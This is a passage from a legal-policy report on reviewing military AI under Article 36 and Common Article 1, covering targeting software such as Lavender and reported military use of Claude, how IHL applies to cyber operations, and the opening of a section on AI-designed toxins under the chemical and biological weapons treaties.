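Australia publishes more about how it would review a weapon like the gun vehicle. It submitted a paper on its review process to the CCW talks in 2018 and has since revised its internal guide. The Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* describes a three-stage review in which lawyers tell the designers what the law requires, decide whether the weapon is lawful, and keep checking it while the army uses it. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026)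 tells staff to seek legal advice "at the earliest opportunity" when they study, develop or buy AI for a weapon system. An internal rule that the department released under freedom of information law requires a review of every new or materially modified weapon before it enters service.

Australia has also convened expert meetings for governments to compare how they review autonomous weapons, in Sydney in 2023 and 2024 and in Geneva in March 2025. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises the national presentations at the Geneva meeting. Goussac and Liivoja argue that such openness about process builds confidence between states even when the results stay secret. That confidence is limited, because a foreign government could learn from the British document that two lawyers would have to sign the review of a gun vehicle, but not whether anyone had tested the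 vehicle in the rain.

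## Reviewing AI that helps choose military targets

Article 36 plainly covers a vehicle that aims and fires its own gun. Decision-support software is a harder case, because it gives a person a list of names or buildings and that person decides whether to attack. Armed forces already use such software in war. Whether Article 36 requires them to review it depends mainly on whether it counts as a means of warfare.

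Lawyers once used "means of warfare" as another word for weapons. Buchan follows the newer view that it also covers equipment that is not itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. On this view, a surveillance system needs a review if it collects and processes information that the force uses to choose targets, but software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate does not.

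### Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy?

Journalists and human rights organisations are the main public sources on Israel's targeting software. According to the reports Buchan draws on, Israel used three such systems in the war with Hamas that began in 2023.

Lavender combines data from many sources to mark suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including low-ranking ones, as possible targets. Analysts check whether each person is a lawful target, and senior intelligence officers make the final choice. Other staff then decide when, where and with what weapon to attack. Gospel works in much the same way but marks buildings and other structures. Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes, because the army reportedly found it more effective to strike them there than in tunnels or bunkers.

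Buchan concludes that all three are means of warfare, even though people make the final decisions. This is easy to accept for Lavender and Gospel, which propose targets. Where's Daddy? looks more like an ordinary tracking tool, since it does not suggest that anyone is a lawful target. But it affects where the attack happens, and a strike on a family home usually endangers more civilians than a strike on a bunker, so it may need a review more than the other two.

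Software that only advises can still meet the definition, which is about what the force can do. An army that gets its targets from Lavender can attack more people than one whose analysts have to find each name themselves, even if a human decides on every strike. Some may object that this human decision makes the software's impact indirect, but a stronger objection is that the definition covers too much. Read literally, it could include a spreadsheet of phone numbers if an intelligence officer used it to find a target. A state could reasonably concentrate its reviews on software that proposes, ranks or locates targets, but the treaty doesn't draw the line there.

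The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so its lawyers must decide whether the software is part of a weapon. A 1979 Army regulation that Buchan quotes counts only components with a direct injuring or damaging effect. Unlike Iron Dome, Lavender leaves several decisions to people between finding a target and attacking it, so an American reviewer might conclude that a similar system needs no review. Israel has not joined the Protocol, so Article 36 did not require it to review any of the three.

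A review might not have changed much. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) argues that Lavender and Gospel could in principle pass an Article 36 review, because the problem lies mostly in how an army uses them. It stresses the volume and speed of their output. If ten analysts each work eight hours a day, they have 48 minutes to check each name when the software proposes 100 a day, but two minutes when it proposes 2,400.

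Assaad and Dorsey are right about a review that looks only at the software, but a reviewer has to assess normal or expected use. That should include how many names the software will produce and how many people will check them. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) adds that people tend to defer to a machine's output even when it is wrong, and often cannot see how unreliable it is. A reviewer would therefore need to test the analysts and the software together, for example by adding false names to the list and counting how many the analysts catch.

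Human Rights Watch also argues that a force that chooses a faster method of attack cannot cite lack of time to excuse not verifying its targets. The rule of precautions requires forces to do what is feasible, and this is a sensible reading of it, because otherwise an army could weaken its own duties by buying faster software.

### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

Lavender reportedly does one task, whereas Claude, a general-purpose model made by the American company Anthropic, can write code, summarise a report or answer questions about a map. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States used Claude in the operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Nobody has confirmed what Claude did, and Anthropic declined to comment on the details.

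Without those details, it is impossible to tell whether Claude was a means of warfare in that operation. It was if it helped planners work out which buildings to strike, but probably not if it only translated documents or summarised the news. The reports about Iran are more specific. According to Human Rights Watch, US forces used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir software platform, together with Claude in the air campaign that began on 28 February 2026. The combined system reportedly helped identify priority targets and select the munitions used against them, which makes it a means of warfare under Buchan's definition.

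A model's civilian origin does not exempt it from legal review. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) recommends a review when a state acquires civilian software for use in conflict. Buchan similarly thinks the duty to review police software begins once the state identifies a military use for it.

No legal review of Claude for either operation appears to be public, and Grantland and colleagues' account of American policy does not mention one. This is weak evidence that no review took place, because governments usually keep these reviews secret. But the United States defines what it must review so narrowly that its policy may not have required one. A review of the software also could not have settled the larger legal issue in Venezuela of whether the United States could lawfully send forces there.

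According to Grantland and colleagues, Anthropic's terms of use prohibit using Claude for violent or destructive purposes, and a possible conflict with these terms led the Pentagon to review the terms of the partnership. Such terms of use have some advantages over Article 36. They can bind a customer that has not joined the Protocol and rule out uses that the law allows, and a supplier can enforce them by withdrawing the service.

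But a supplier can enforce its terms only against uses it knows about, and those are hard to discover when the customer's operations are classified. The customer can also press for different terms or find another supplier. Assaad and Dorsey point out that Meta, like Google, quietly dropped a long-standing commitment not to let its AI be used in weapons or surveillance. The reported use of Claude in Iran came after the Venezuela operation, so Anthropic's terms, whatever they allowed at the time, did not prevent Claude from being used in targeting.

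Terms of use also serve a different purpose from a legal review. They set out what a customer may do with the model, but they don't establish how often it mistakes a civilian for a fighter. A company could ban all violent uses without measuring that error rate, and an army could comply with a more permissive contract and still break the law.

### Four features that weaken reviews

Goussac and Liivoja identify four features of military AI that make legal reviews less effective: how many things it can do, how often it changes, how hard it is to test, and how much of the relevant information companies hold.

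For a model like Claude, the hardest thing to review is its range of uses. No reviewer can decide whether Claude is lawful in general, because that depends on the use. Goussac and Liivoja therefore want reviews to identify the conditions in which an army can use a system lawfully. A reviewer might approve a model for summarising intercepted messages and prohibit everything else until a further review. But a general-purpose model will respond to almost any request. An officer with access to the approved summariser could ask it which house to bomb, so the restriction would also need technical limits and someone to check the logs.

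Testing is unreliable because AI systems can be opaque and may fail when conditions differ from those in their training data. They are also vulnerable to deliberate tampering. In Buchan's example, an attacker alters the appearance of a school bus so that a system mistakes it for a military transport vehicle. Trials with unaltered buses would not reveal this weakness. Human Rights Watch adds that data from one war may be poorly suited to testing systems for use in another.

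Decision-support systems are also harder to test than the gun vehicle. In a vehicle trial, the engineers know which volunteers are playing civilians. When software marks a man as a member of an armed group, the army may never find out whether he was one, especially if it then kills him. An error rate based on analysts' opinions measures how often the software disagrees with the analysts, who may make the same mistakes.

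If experts cannot show that a system is predictable and secure, Buchan thinks the reviewer should impose strict conditions, such as using it only for defence, only in stable environments or only under direct human control. The last condition adds little for software that already leaves the decision to a person. Requiring the analyst to confirm each target from a source the software had not used would help more.

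The reviewer also depends on the supplier. Goussac and Liivoja note that companies hold much of the information and expertise a review requires, and may withhold it to protect trade secrets or avoid liability. According to SIPRI's *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026), many AI products will need constant monitoring and updates from their suppliers after the sale, and forces without enough technical knowledge will rely on suppliers' advice during use.

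A government has the most leverage before it signs the contract. A flyer for SIPRI's *Responsible procurement of military AI* (2026) describes procurement as the phase when states carry out legal reviews and set requirements for how people and machines work together. Assaad and Dorsey would have states buy only systems that have been shown to comply with the law. The contract could also give the reviewer access to test results and require notice of every update. This would deal with part of the industry problem and make the updates easier to manage.

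### When an updated model becomes new again

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, means and methods, but a supplier may change an AI model every month. Lawyers have proposed two main ways of deciding when a change requires another review.

Under Buchan's material-change test, software that defends a state's networks would need a new review if engineers modified it to pursue attackers into their networks. He argues that the law does not require continuous review. Australia's 2024 guide, by contrast, extends the review of autonomous weapons beyond their entry into service. Assaad and Dorsey likewise think a single review before deployment is not enough for models that change afterwards.

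These approaches would treat four changes to a target-nomination system differently:

| Change | Review after material change | Review throughout service |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier corrects a spelling mistake on the screen | No new review | The reviewer notes the change |
| The supplier retrains the model on recent intelligence | New review if the effect is material | The reviewer sees test results for every version |
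| Faster processing triples the number of names per day | New review if someone recognises that analysts can't keep up | The reviewer tracks how long analysts spend on each name |
| The army takes the same model to a different war | Open to argument, since only the setting has changed | The reviewer checks performance in the new setting |

The wording of Article 36 supports Buchan's approach, because it mentions studying, developing, acquiring and adopting something new, but not using it. His approach also saves work, which matters because few states have reviewers. A lawyer who had to approve every update might soon start approving them without reading the test results.

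The weakness of his approach is that somebody has to notice that a change is material. Suppose 5% of a system's nominations are wrong when it passes review, and each monthly update adds 0.3 percentage points. No single update looks important, but after a year the error rate is 8.6%. If the system nominates 1,000 people a month, it now nominates 86 people wrongly each month instead of 50.

Tests would probably miss the monthly change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)² independent cases for each version. That is about 85,000 cases for a rise from 5% to 5.3%, but only about 760 for a rise from 5% to 8.6%. Running the same cases on both versions can reduce these numbers, but the larger rise remains far easier to detect. The tester should therefore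 compare each update with the version that passed review as well as with last month's version.

Sometimes people change how they use the software. According to Assaad and Dorsey, Project Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and its operators later adapted it for targeting by experimenting with it. They think such a change should trigger a new review. Buchan's test would probably trigger one too, but only if the reviewer heard about the new use. A rule that relied on the supplier's announcements would not have triggered a review, because the new use didn't require an update.

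A model that learns while in service causes a similar problem, because its behaviour can change without anyone deciding to change it. The reviewer could require the army to use a fixed version and install only updates that have passed tests. But the fixed version would gradually go out of date, and an army under attack might not wait for the tests.

In practice, the two approaches require much of the same work. A reviewer following Buchan's approach needs test results and records of use to tell whether an update is material, and one following Australia's does not have to repeat the whole legal analysis every month. The best arrangement is probably to monitor the system throughout its service and begin a full review when its errors, output or use move outside limits set in the original approval. This goes further than Article 36 clearly requires, but without monitoring, reviewers applying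 a material-change rule would find such changes largely by chance.

### What cyber weapons teach

Military lawyers have already dealt with tools that change quickly. Engineers usually build a cyber weapon for a particular operation or target and may have to modify it often as the target's network changes. The Lieber Institute article cites the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study by international experts of how law applies to cyber operations. The manual calls for a new legal review after a "significant" change, but not after a minor one that leaves the tool's operational effects the same. The article suggests using the same standard for AI but says the boundary is difficult to draw.

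The standard works better for cyber weapons than for AI models. An engineer who modifies a conventional cyber tool can often explain which function changed. Retraining a model can alter its answers in many situations, and its developer may not know which situations are affected until someone tests the model. Reviewers therefore have to judge whether an update is minor by measuring its effect, because even a small amount of new training data can change a model's behavior substantially.

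Germany reviews cyber tools alongside operational planning and combines the review with the precautions required before an attack. The Lieber Institute article calls this a useful model for AI. This approach helps because the lawyer knows the actual target and can ask about the civilians who depend on it. Most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts went further and accepted a legal adviser's advice to the commander in place of a formal review.

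The German model can cover only part of the review that targeting software needs. A cyber tool may have one target, which the lawyer can study in advance, but a system like Lavender may propose thousands of people whom nobody has yet identified. A lawyer in the operations room can assess one strike but cannot discover that the software is wrong about 8.6% of the people it proposes. Someone has to measure the error rate in a central review, with enough time and data, and give it to the lawyer who advises on each attack.

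### Common Article 1 as a wider basis

The definitions of "means of warfare" and "new" matter because Article 36 uses these terms. Goussac and Liivoja derive a duty to review from Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, and this duty does not depend on either term. They see it as a due diligence duty, meaning a state must take reasonable steps to prevent violations of IHL.

Common Article 1 covers more than weapons, means or methods of warfare, and it still applies after a force starts using them. A state could therefore have to check a general-purpose model even if the state's lawyers considered it only office software. The state could also have to check the model again after an update, whether or not the update made the model "new".

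Buchan's narrower version of this duty, described earlier, is compatible with Goussac and Liivoja's point about later changes. The duty may start later than the one in Article 36 and last longer, but it would not require a state to check software against human rights law or the rules on when a state may use force abroad.

The main difficulty is that Common Article 1 does not mention reviews. A government could argue that training its operators and having a lawyer approve each strike are reasonable steps, and that a formal review is unnecessary. That argument is weak if nobody has measured the software's errors, because the lawyer cannot tell how far to trust its output. It is stronger if the army has tested the software thoroughly without calling it a review. Common Article 1 therefore gives states a good reason to examine targeting software, but leaves them freer to choose how.

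### What a review cannot decide

Goussac and Liivoja conclude that legal reviews of military AI are essential but insufficient. They are essential because the law requires them. National reviews are also the main way for a state to show that its systems can be used lawfully, because military AI, unlike nuclear and chemical weapons, has no international inspectors.

Better testing and contracts could reduce the four weaknesses, but Goussac and Liivoja call reviews insufficient for a more basic reason, which is that a review applies existing law and cannot create new standards. No treaty sets a minimum time for checking a name on a target list or a maximum number of names per analyst. One reviewer may find two minutes too short for a particular system while a reviewer in another country accepts thirty seconds, and neither decision binds anyone else.

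Human Rights Watch proposes filling this gap with an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions, until states have rules on data, human control, speed and scale. A moratorium would protect civilians from errors that reviewers cannot yet measure, but it is very unlikely to happen soon, because senior American officials credit AI with much of the pace and scale of the campaign in Iran. Some critics blame excessive reliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian deaths in the same campaign.

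Reviews could still help states write such rules. Goussac and Liivoja point out that reviews give states practical experience of how the law applies to particular systems. If several countries found that analysts stopped catching false names when they had less than ten minutes to check each name, negotiators would have a much better basis for a limit. But they could use that evidence only if governments shared it.

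### A Coruña and Geneva in 2026

States discussed these issues at two large meetings in 2026. The third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series for governments, companies, researchers and campaigners, took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February. Its non-binding outcome document, *Pathways to Action*, asks states to review AI-enabled weapons, means and methods of warfare in line with their existing obligations, and to share how they conduct these reviews where national security allows.

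It does not settle whether decision-support systems are means of warfare. But it calls for them to support human judgement without replacing it, and for states to update risk assessments as systems and conditions change. Its most useful recommendation for general-purpose models is to link each system to "defined use cases" for which the system has been tested and validated. Under such a rule, approval to analyse video would not have extended to choosing targets.

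Only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit signed the declaration, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Around 60, including the United States, had endorsed the "blueprint for action" from the earlier summits. REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 supporters, not including the United States, China, Russia or Israel. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) notes that the declaration left out three of the five core recommendations of REAIM's own expert commission.

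The second meeting was an informal exchange at the UN in Geneva from 15 to 17 June. *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, 2026) traces it to a General Assembly process that began in 2024. The exchange covered military AI in general, unlike the CCW talks. UNODA's *AIMD Informal Exchanges Agenda* (2026) listed decision-support systems, the limits on testing military AI, and how states take account of those limits over a system's life.

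The United States did not attend the meeting. Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary exchanges of information. Russia opposed anything binding, and participants reached no consensus on what to do. They largely agreed that more talks would be useful, and according to GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), such talks might lead to a permanent forum. The meeting put decision-support systems on the UN's agenda but gave reviewers no new standard to apply.

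In October the UN Institute for Disarmament Research announced a separate forum on military AI and began consulting companies about guidelines for responsible conduct, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The guidelines will be voluntary, so a reviewer who needs a supplier's test data will still have to get it through the contract or national law.

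## How old rules were applied to cyber operations

States have no treaty on how they may use computer networks against one another in war. The UN Convention against Cybercrime deals with criminals. Governments have instead spent two decades working out how rules written for bombs and soldiers apply to malicious code, which makes cyber operations the fullest recent example of states trying to fill a gap in the law through interpretation alone.

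### How a word from 1858 came to cover tourists

The San Juan River belongs to Nicaragua, but a treaty of 1858 gives Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate part of it "con objetos de comercio". In the ICJ case *Navigational and Related Rights* (2009), the two countries disagreed about whether Costa Rican boats could carry tourists. Nicaragua translated the phrase as "with articles of trade". It added that even if the phrase meant "for the purposes of commerce", commerce in 1858 meant buying and selling goods. Costa Rica argued that commerce covered almost any dealings between people, including visits by officials to riverside villages.

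The Court rejected both readings. It found that "objetos" meant "purposes", partly because the treaty goes on to say "whether with Nicaragua", which makes little sense after "articles of trade". Both countries had also translated the word as "purposes" in 1887. The Court then held that "commerce" should have its present meaning. When the parties to a treaty use a generic term that they know is likely to change in meaning, and the treaty is to last for a very long time or indefinitely, a court should presume that they intended the meaning to change. Carrying passengers for money is commerce today, so the treaty allowed the tourist boats.

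This reasoning has limits. Police boats and free trips still fell outside "commerce", even in its modern sense. The Court let villagers travel to school or to a doctor, but it inferred that right from the treaty as a whole. The presumption also concerns what the parties intended, and the Court acknowledged that it had kept a term's original meaning in earlier cases, such as "dispute" in a treaty of 1836.

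Opinio Juris' *Milanovic on the ICJ's Method of Treaty Interpretation* (2009) describes the international lawyer Marko Milanovic's criticism that the International Court of Justice was confused about what interpretation involves. A paying tourist may be a new example of an old idea of commerce, in which case the meaning of "commerce" never changed. The distinction between a new example and a new meaning also matters for cyber operations. Code that makes a generator catch fire is a new way of doing something the 1977 rules plainly cover, but treating a deleted file as a destroyed object may require a new meaning of "object".

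Subsequent practice can change a treaty's meaning from what the parties originally intended. But the Court based this on a tacit agreement between the parties, so it is not enough that many of them prefer the new reading. Such an agreement is much harder to show for Additional Protocol I, which has more than 170 parties, than for the 1858 treaty, which had two.

### What the UN experts agreed

The main forum for cyber law was a series of UN Groups of Governmental Experts, each with 15 to 25 countries, which adopted reports by consensus. The first began work in 2004. In 2013 a group agreed that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, "is applicable and is essential to maintaining peace and stability" in the use of information technology. The 2015 report also noted the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction, which are the core of international humanitarian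 law (IHL), but did not clearly accept that IHL applied. The next group ended in 2017 without adopting a report.

The 2021 report finally named international humanitarian law (IHL). The UN experts noted that IHL applies only in armed conflict, called for more study of "how and when" its principles apply to cyber operations, and added that recalling these principles does not legitimise or encourage conflict. Just Security's *The Sixth United Nations GGE and International Law in Cyberspace* calls the mention of IHL the report's one major step forward, though hardly news to specialists. The International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement's *Power of humanity* (2022) calls it a landmark shift after years of limited progress.

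Both descriptions are fair. The International Court of Justice had held in 1996 that IHL applies to all weapons, including future ones, so the experts were accepting something that had been fairly clear for 17 years. But the group included experts from the United States, China and Russia, and governments find it harder to deny a principle that their own experts have accepted.

These reports do not bind states, but they carry political weight because the General Assembly welcomed them. They are good evidence that states accept the general principle, but they are too vague to show agreement on what a particular treaty term means.

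After 2019 the discussion moved to two working groups open to all UN members. In July 2025 the second adopted a final report that left out explicit language on IHL. A permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, replaced the working groups and held its first substantive session in July 2026. Switzerland spoke there for 33 states that regretted the omission and wanted IHL to be a priority (UN transcript, *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, 2026).

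Other governments wanted more caution. Cuba rejected the "automatic" application of IHL to cyberspace because it feared that states would then treat a cyberattack as an armed attack and respond with force in self-defence. Venezuela also opposed automatic application, and China called for "greater prudence". Brazil replied that if applying IHL to cyber operations legitimised cyber war, then IHL's existence would legitimise war in general. Cuba's worry is reasonable, but it concerns the rules on when a state may use force, and IHL gives no state a right to start a war.

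### National positions and the Tallinn Manual

The UN reports stayed general, so the detail has come from governments' own statements. In *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, Biggio and Kastelic (2026) count 36 states that had published a national position on international law in cyberspace by the end of 2025, 32 of which discussed IHL. The African Union and the European Union have also published common positions. The EU told the July meeting that more than 100 states had set out their views, either individually or through such a group.

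A position paper is a state's official view of the law. It does not bind other states, but it is evidence of what that state accepts as law, which counts towards customary international law. It can also help show whether the parties to a treaty agree on what the treaty means. A government that later does what its own paper calls unlawful can expect other states to ask why.

Scholars filled in much of the rest. The best-known work is the *Tallinn Manual*, from NATO's cyber defence centre (the CCDCOE) in Tallinn, Estonia. The first edition, in 2013, covered the most serious operations, including those in armed conflict. The second, by nineteen international lawyers in 2017, added the everyday intrusions that states face in peacetime. Legal advisers use the manual widely, but it represents only its authors' views, not those of NATO or any state. Under the ICJ's list of sources, it would count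 only as scholarly writing.

Unusually, lawyers published detailed rules before most governments had stated their views, so the early national papers were partly replies to their book. The CCDCOE has since started work on a third edition, and asked experts in its call for contributions how the rules should change in light of emerging state practice.

### Whether disabling a system is an attack

Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions all apply to a cyber operation that meets this definition. In other cyber operations, commanders must still take constant care to spare civilians, and CCDCOE's *Military objectives* adds that they may direct the operation only at military objectives. Biggio and Kastelic agree when they introduce the rules, but in a later worked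 example they treat an operation that isn't an attack as free of the limits that follow from distinction. The restriction to military objectives may therefore be less secure than it sounds.

Lawyers already define violence by its consequences, so code that causes a fire is an attack. Cases without physical damage are harder, such as when an army's code shuts down a civilian power company's control system for a week and engineers fix it by reinstalling the software.

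On the narrow reading, this is an attack only if the army expected it to injure people or physically damage something. Israel states this view most clearly. It would count a loss of function that leads to physical damage, such as cutting the power to a military airfield when this is likely to make an aircraft crash. Australia, Britain, Czechia and Denmark compare the effects with those of conventional weapons. The *Tallinn Manual* adds an intermediate case, counting a loss of function as damage if the repair requires new physical parts.

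The ICRC and others read "attack" broadly enough to include disabling a system. France counts an operation as an attack when the target no longer provides its service, "whether temporarily or permanently, reversibly or not". Germany includes harm to communication systems and the information on them. Pakistan focuses on data that critical infrastructure needs, and Japan gives the example of a medical institution that can no longer function.

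Biggio and Kastelic found 24 national positions that mention the issue. Twelve take the wide view, six take the narrow one, and the other six do not take a side. This count depends on judgement. Biggio and Kastelic classify New Zealand's view as narrow because its paper refers to a loss of functionality "equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack", while CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* classifies it as wide.

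The narrow view fits the word "violence" better, while the wide view fits the purpose of protecting civilians. The wide view also has some support in the text, because the Protocol defines military objectives partly by the advantage gained from their destruction or "neutralization", which suggests its drafters knew an attack could disable something without destroying it. But France's version of this view seems too wide, since read literally, it would count a ten-minute outage of a ministry's website as an attack. A test of serious loss of function would avoid this, but states would have to agree on what is serious.

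### Whether data is an object

The Protocol protects "civilian objects" from attack. The ICRC's 1987 commentary described an object as something visible and tangible, which a database is not. Israel and Denmark therefore hold that data is not an object. Denmark accepts, in its position in the Cyber Policy Portal, that destroying data can still be an attack if it foreseeably causes injury, death or physical damage.

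Seven states take the opposite view, including Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, France and Germany. Costa Rica wants protection for medical, bank, tax and social security data because a digital society depends on them. The ICRC argues that leaving essential civilian data unprotected would create "an important protection gap", although it admits that the question remains unresolved. Two more states say the question needs further study, and no others have published a view.

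The Court's reasoning about commerce on the San Juan supports the wide view, because "object" is at least as generic as "commerce" and the Protocol has no end date. But by 2009 most people would have called a tourist boat a commercial business, and it is less clear that ordinary speakers today would call a tax record an object. Someone who thinks they wouldn't can accept the Court's method and still reject the wide view.

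Subsequent practice does not settle either dispute. Eighteen states have chosen a side on "attack" and nine on data, and one of them, Israel, is not a party to the Protocol. The remaining parties have mostly said nothing. Brazil warned in July 2026 that a state does not accept a position merely by failing to protest against it. This rule is sensible when so many governments have no lawyer to write the protest, but it also means that the positions of seven states do not become an agreement because other states are silent.

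### What follows for a hospital whose records are erased

Suppose two states are at war, and one erases patient records in a civilian hospital on the other side. IHL applies to this case, but it would not apply to a criminal gang that did the same in peacetime. The table compares a state that takes the narrow view of both "attack" and "object" with one that takes the wide view of both.

| What the attacker does and expects | Narrow view, as in Israel and Denmark | Wide view, as in France and Germany |
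|---|---|---|
| Erases the records on purpose, expecting no injuries | Not an attack | An attack on a civilian object, and so unlawful |
| Erases the records on purpose, expecting patients to die from wrong treatment | An attack on civilians, and so unlawful | The same |
| Erases military files on a shared server, expecting to lose the hospital's records too but no injuries | Not an attack, so no proportionality test | An attack, in which the lost records count as civilian harm |
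| Bombs the building that houses the server | An attack, but the lost records count only through any injuries they cause | An attack, in which the lost records count in themselves |

Most of the difference is in the first and third rows. A commander who takes the narrow view and expects an attack to erase 40,000 patients' records but injure nobody has no civilian losses to weigh. It is also unclear what the commander should have expected. A hospital without records may not know who is allergic to penicillin, so a careful planner would foresee injuries in many cases that a careless one would call harmless.

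The Fourth Geneva Convention also protects the hospital. It requires states at war to respect and protect civilian hospitals at all times, whether or not an operation counts as an attack. For this reason, Gisel, Rodenhäuser and Dörmann (2020), in *Twenty years on*, treat such special protection separately from the rules on attacks. Erasing the records of a working hospital stops it from treating people properly, which is very hard to reconcile with a duty to respect it. Israel also accepts limits on operations short of an attack. Its position in the Cyber Policy Portal is that parties must consider the danger to civilians in all their military operations.

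So a deliberate erasure is probably unlawful on either view. The two disputes matter more for a bank, a pension office or an election register, which have no comparable special protection. On the narrow view, a state at war could wipe a pension database without applying the proportionality test if it expected no one to be hurt.

The wide view may also require an attacker to use a cyber operation instead of a physical attack. Biggio and Kastelic consider a data centre that holds military files. If the files count as objects, they can be a target separate from the building. An attacker who can gain a similar advantage by erasing the files or destroying the building must choose the option that endangers civilians less, which may be erasing the files.

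### How well the method worked

By interpreting existing law, states have come to agree widely on the broadest question, whether international law applies to cyber operations at all. At the July 2026 meeting, even Iran, which wants new binding rules, accepted that the general principles of international law apply. Governments that do publish their views tend to favour giving civilians more protection. States made these gains without having to ratify a new treaty.

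But the process was slow. Nine years passed between the first expert group and the 2013 report, and another eight before a report explicitly mentioned IHL. Four years later, that explicit language was dropped. A consensus report can be weaker than the one before it, whereas a treaty in force keeps its articles even if delegates at the next meeting fail to agree on them.

States also still disagree over whether they need a treaty. According to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), Russia pressed for binding agreements at the July session, and China called Russia's draft convention a good basis for discussion. Iran argued that states would not have negotiated the cybercrime convention if existing law were enough. South Korea and Israel thought existing law was sufficient, and Ireland called new binding rules premature. The forum works by consensus, so either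 camp can block the other.

Small states were mostly absent from the detailed work. Kiribati, a Pacific country of 120,000 people, sent three people to the July session. Its delegate said that one of them would have to draft the country's position on international law and "must do everything else" as well. Kiribati had already spent three years on the cybercrime negotiations, and the delegate said its own networks were no better defended by the end. It asked for legal training first and a discussion of new obligations later. Of the UN's 193 members, 157 had no position of their own at the end of 2025.

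States also kept many outside experts out of the forum. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) reports that they blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied to take part. Any one state could block an applicant without giving a reason. Britain complained that those blocked included the University of Exeter, whose scholars had helped write CCDCOE's *Handbook on Developing a National Position on International Law and Cyber Activities*. The handbook is for governments drafting their positions, and is meant to help with the shortage that Kiribati described.

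### What this implies for AI

A process that needs eight years to name a body of law looks badly suited to AI models whose abilities change within months, but this matters less for rules that depend on an operation's effects. Whether erasing a database is an attack, for example, depends on those effects, which are the same whether a person or an AI agent types the commands. A state that settles its view on data now will therefore not have to reopen the issue when a better model comes out.

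Rules that depend on what a tool can do are harder. IHL requires a commander to take feasible precautions, and what is feasible changes as software gets better at checking targets. The general standard can adapt without a new text, but a position paper that detailed which checks an AI system can perform reliably might be out of date by the time the foreign ministry approved it. Papers on AI would last longer if they set out the result a state must achieve and left the technical details to guidance that officials can revise quickly.

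Some states have begun to set out their views. In November 2022, China submitted a position paper to the CCW on the military uses of AI (China Justice Observer, *China Submits Position Paper on Regulating AI's Military Applications*, 2022). In February 2023, the United States issued a political declaration on military AI and autonomy, which Grantland and colleagues describe as an attempt to define irresponsible behaviour in more detail than the first REAIM summit had. The non-binding declaration calls on states to use AI in line with international law and to make its design and documentation open to audit.

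The closest equivalent to the collected cyber positions is the UN's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), in which the Secretary-General summarised submissions from states under a General Assembly resolution. It covers the opportunities and challenges of military AI in general, a much broader subject than the meaning of "attack". The European Parliament has also produced a report on how international law applies to civil and military AI, listed in the OECD's *Resolution on AI* (2025), but a parliament's resolution is not the position of a state.

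Cyber and AI diplomacy are also starting to overlap. The working group that ended in 2025 had no mandate to discuss AI, but the Global Mechanism can discuss it. The Mechanism's chair also co-chairs the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. That month, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs warned in *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026) that AI was lowering the threshold for cyberattacks and conflict between countries.

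Lawyers who work on weapons reviews also want to reuse the legal tools developed for cyber operations. The Lieber Institute article on war algorithms recommends collections of real incidents, invented scenarios and surveys of state practice, which already help officials decide whether a cyber operation is an attack. Scenarios are probably the most useful of these for AI, because officials can rerun them when a new model appears and check whether their legal answer still holds. Estonia published its first legal position on cyber operations in 2019 and is already reviewing it for the third time, and a government that writes one on AI should expect to revise it more often.

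## AI-designed toxins and the chemical and biological weapons treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 define weapons mainly by their purpose. Both treaties therefore cover substances that nobody had invented when states signed them, including any designed with AI. If the treaties had defined weapons by how they work, states might have had to revise the definitions whenever the technology changed.

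### A definition based on purpose

Article I of the BWC forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain biological agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", unless peaceful purposes such as medicine or protection justify their type and quantity. The ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention* describes toxins as poisonous products of organisms and notes that the treaty also covers synthetic toxins.

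The CWC works in a similar way. It defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Such a chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons.

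Whether a toxic chemical counts as a weapon depends on its intended use, a rule lawyers call the general-purpose criterion. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, but armies also used it as a weapon in the First World War. A tonne of chlorine at a waterworks is lawful, but it would be a chemical weapon if an army kept it to gas enemy soldiers.

Under this criterion, courts do not need evolutionary interpretation to apply the treaties to a new poison, because a substance invented in 2026 falls within the meaning the treaties already had in 1972 and 1993.

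### A toxin that no organism makes

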